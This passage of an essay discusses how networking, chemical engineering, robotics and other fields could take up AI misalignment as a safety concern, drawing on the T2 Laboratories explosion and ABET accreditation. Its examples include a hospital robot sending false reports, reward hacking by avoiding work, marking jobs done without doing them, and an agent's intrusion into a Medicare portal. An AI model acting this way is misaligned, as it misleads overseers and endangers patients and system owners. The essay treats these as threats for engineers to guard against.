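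Some evidence suggests that the sections became useful. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) extracted the security recommendations from the standards for QUIC, a protocol for sending data across the internet, and used them as a checklist to see what different programs had implemented. But good security sections don't guarantee good standards. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) examined RPKI, a system that helps networks check who may announce which internet addresses, and found that many of its security and stability problems came from vague or conflicting standards rather than programmers' mistakes.

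The existing guidance would mostly not cover misalignment. Rescorla and Korver generally assume that an attacker controls the connection but that the machines at each end have not been compromised. In the hospital robot's case, the connection is fine, but the robot at one end is sending false reports. The closest item in the guidance is "inappropriate usage", in which an authorised user does something forbidden, but that would apply only if the hospital had forbidden the false reports.

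The IETF could add to the list of threats an authorised agent that sends valid but false or harmful messages. Engineers designing a protocol for robot status reports would then have to explain how a hospital could limit the damage, or why the problem was out of scope. Many would say it was out of scope, often correctly, but they would at least have considered it.

No such addition seems to be under way. *Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025) proposed a new section for internet standards, but the section was meant to help AI agents write code from them. The draft expired in May 2026 with no formal standing.

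### From an explosion to an accreditation rule

On 19 December 2007, a runaway chemical reaction caused an explosion at T2 Laboratories, a petrol additive manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. It killed four people and injured 32, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The people who designed the process had not recognised all of its hazards. Although one of them had a degree in chemical engineering, they had little or no experience with reactive chemistry.

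The board's investigators looked beyond the company to what chemical engineers learn. *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation* reports that most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognise or manage reactive hazards. The board can't fine anyone or change a degree, so it asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers to work with ABET, the accreditor. The institute proposed a broader rule than the board had requested, covering all the hazards of chemical processes. ABET approved it in October 2011, and CSB (2012) praised the result.

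The rule came less than four years after the explosion, which is fast for a change to every accredited degree in a subject. But chemical engineers had begun preparing much earlier. A toxic gas leak in Bhopal, India, shocked the industry in 1984, and a year later it set up a centre for process safety. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. A committee published books of homework problems and gave them away, and in 1990 two engineers published the first textbook suitable for undergraduates. A programme that started in 1992 with 37 universities developed 70 teaching modules, and companies ran workshops for lecturers. When the accreditor required the subject, a lecturer who knew little about it could therefore find a textbook and a set of exercises.

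The share of departments with a compulsory course on process safety has risen since then:

| Survey year | Departments that responded | With a compulsory course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | nearly half |

Different departments answered each time, and in 2023 the organisers emailed lecturers they knew, who may have been unusually interested in safety. The rise also began before the rule took effect in autumn 2012, so the rule can't explain all of it. A department can comply without a separate course, and in 2023 most taught process safety within other subjects.

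Programs that taught safety only through other subjects, however, expected less of their students. A decade after the rule, *Modernizing Satisfaction of the ABET/Aiche Process Safety Criterion* (2022) still called safety training "far from standardized". None of these figures shows whether graduates cause fewer accidents.

The rule also affected control engineering. *From "Process Control" to "Process Control and Safety"* (2015) describes how the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, met it by turning its process control course into one on "process control and safety". The control part became more practical, with computers replacing most of the mathematics that students used to do by hand. Control lecturers elsewhere have already proposed similar reforms to attract students, so a lesson on safety could fit into a course they want to change anyway.

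Outside pressure can also act quickly on a single company, which is another reason to expect results from it. California restricted Waymo's freeway permit within a week of the November incidents, whereas ABET took years. But quick pressure doesn't guarantee a lasting fix, as Waymo's repeated closed-lane incidents show.

Misalignment is also harder to identify as the cause of an accident. When a chemical plant exploded, everyone could see it, and investigators could reconstruct the reaction. If a patient died because the hospital robot had dropped a delivery, the hospital might record that the medicine was late and blame the lift. Engineers can learn about misalignment from an accident only if somebody keeps the robot's records and knows what to look for in them.

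### Would new vocabulary displace old safety work?

Engineers have good reason to be wary of taking on new worries. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that critics make against much of AI safety. They say concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In engineering, the argument would be that talk of alignment could displace safety practice that already works. Suppose a team has 40 hours to review a delivery robot before launch. If it uses ten of them to check whether the planner might be deceptive, it has ten fewer to check for brake failure, a risk for which it has much better evidence.

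The terminology may also cause problems. "Safe" already has a precise meaning in control theory, and a mechanic may take "misaligned" to mean that a robot's parts are out of position. A company could also rename its existing tests "alignment evaluations" and appear to have done something new. Roytburg and Miller mention a related criticism, "safetywashing", of research that substitutes technical benchmarks for judgements about values.

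Engineers can consider misalignment without adopting most of its vocabulary. ABET added process hazards to its chemical engineering criteria with the phrase "including the hazards associated with these processes", which any chemical engineer could understand. Rescorla and Korver wrote about messages and machines, which network engineers already worked with. The hospital team could keep its usual list of hazards and ask, for each entry, whether the planner could cause it while scoring well on its reward. That might take an hour or two, and the team would still give most of its attention to the brakes.

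This doesn't completely remove the need to cut other material. The course in Maryland had to drop most of its handwritten mathematics, and another course might have to drop something more useful. Engineers also need a few of the new terms. An engineer who notices that a robot scores well by avoiding work can solve the problem much faster after learning that it is called reward hacking and that people have written about it for years.

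### Which route suits which field?

The routes differ in how fast they work, how deeply they change what people do, and how easily people can comply without thinking. These ratings are judgements based on very few cases.

| Route | Speed | Depth | Risk of empty compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who work in two fields | Slow, because few people do | Deep, but mostly for them and their colleagues | Low, since nobody makes them do it |
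| Research funding | Months to start, but easy to reverse | Deep for funded teams | Moderate, since applicants can relabel old work |
| Gatekeepers' rules | Immediate on paper, ten years from first rule to full guidance on internet security | Shallow until authors have guidance and reviewers check | High at first |
| Accidents and law | Days for one company, years for a profession | Deep if teaching material is ready and the cause is clear | Moderate, since organisations may fix only what investigators found |

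The routes work best together. *Integrating Process Safety across the Curriculum* uses a model of change with four strategies: policy, a shared vision, teaching material and reflective teachers. The history of internet security fits this model quite well, because the rule came first and accomplished little until people wrote supporting material.

The case for gatekeeping is strongest in networking. Engineers who write internet standards must already include a section about threats, which a steering group reads, so they would only have to add AI misalignment as a threat and give a worked example. This would affect internet standards but not the networking products that companies design for themselves.

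In robotics, outside pressure is likely to matter most, because robots can hurt people and regulators already investigate some of them. Roboticists could prepare as chemical engineers did, by writing exercises and case studies before a serious accident creates demand for them. Those who already organise alignment workshops are well placed to do this. Robot makers would also have to keep records that let investigators tell whether a misaligned planner or a broken sensor caused an accident.

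Control engineering probably needs people and money first. Its researchers value theorems, and a funder could attract them with a well-defined problem, such as how to certify a controller when the planner above it may be pursuing the wrong goal. ARIA or another funder would do well to support pairs of researchers, one from control and one from AI safety, for longer than a programme that changes direction after two years would. Teaching could follow, as it did in Maryland, once there was settled material to teach.

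Distributed systems is the field where a route for safety norms is hardest to find, because companies build many of its products privately and no single body approves new cloud services. Engineers who help train large models already work beside machine-learning researchers, so some may learn about misalignment from them. Engineers who run databases or hospital fleet services have less contact with those researchers, and may first take an interest when an agent does something like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal on a system they maintain. A large customer could get their attention sooner. For example, a hospital group buying fleet software could ask every bidder how its service would detect a robot that marks jobs as done without doing them, and refuse to buy from those with no answer.
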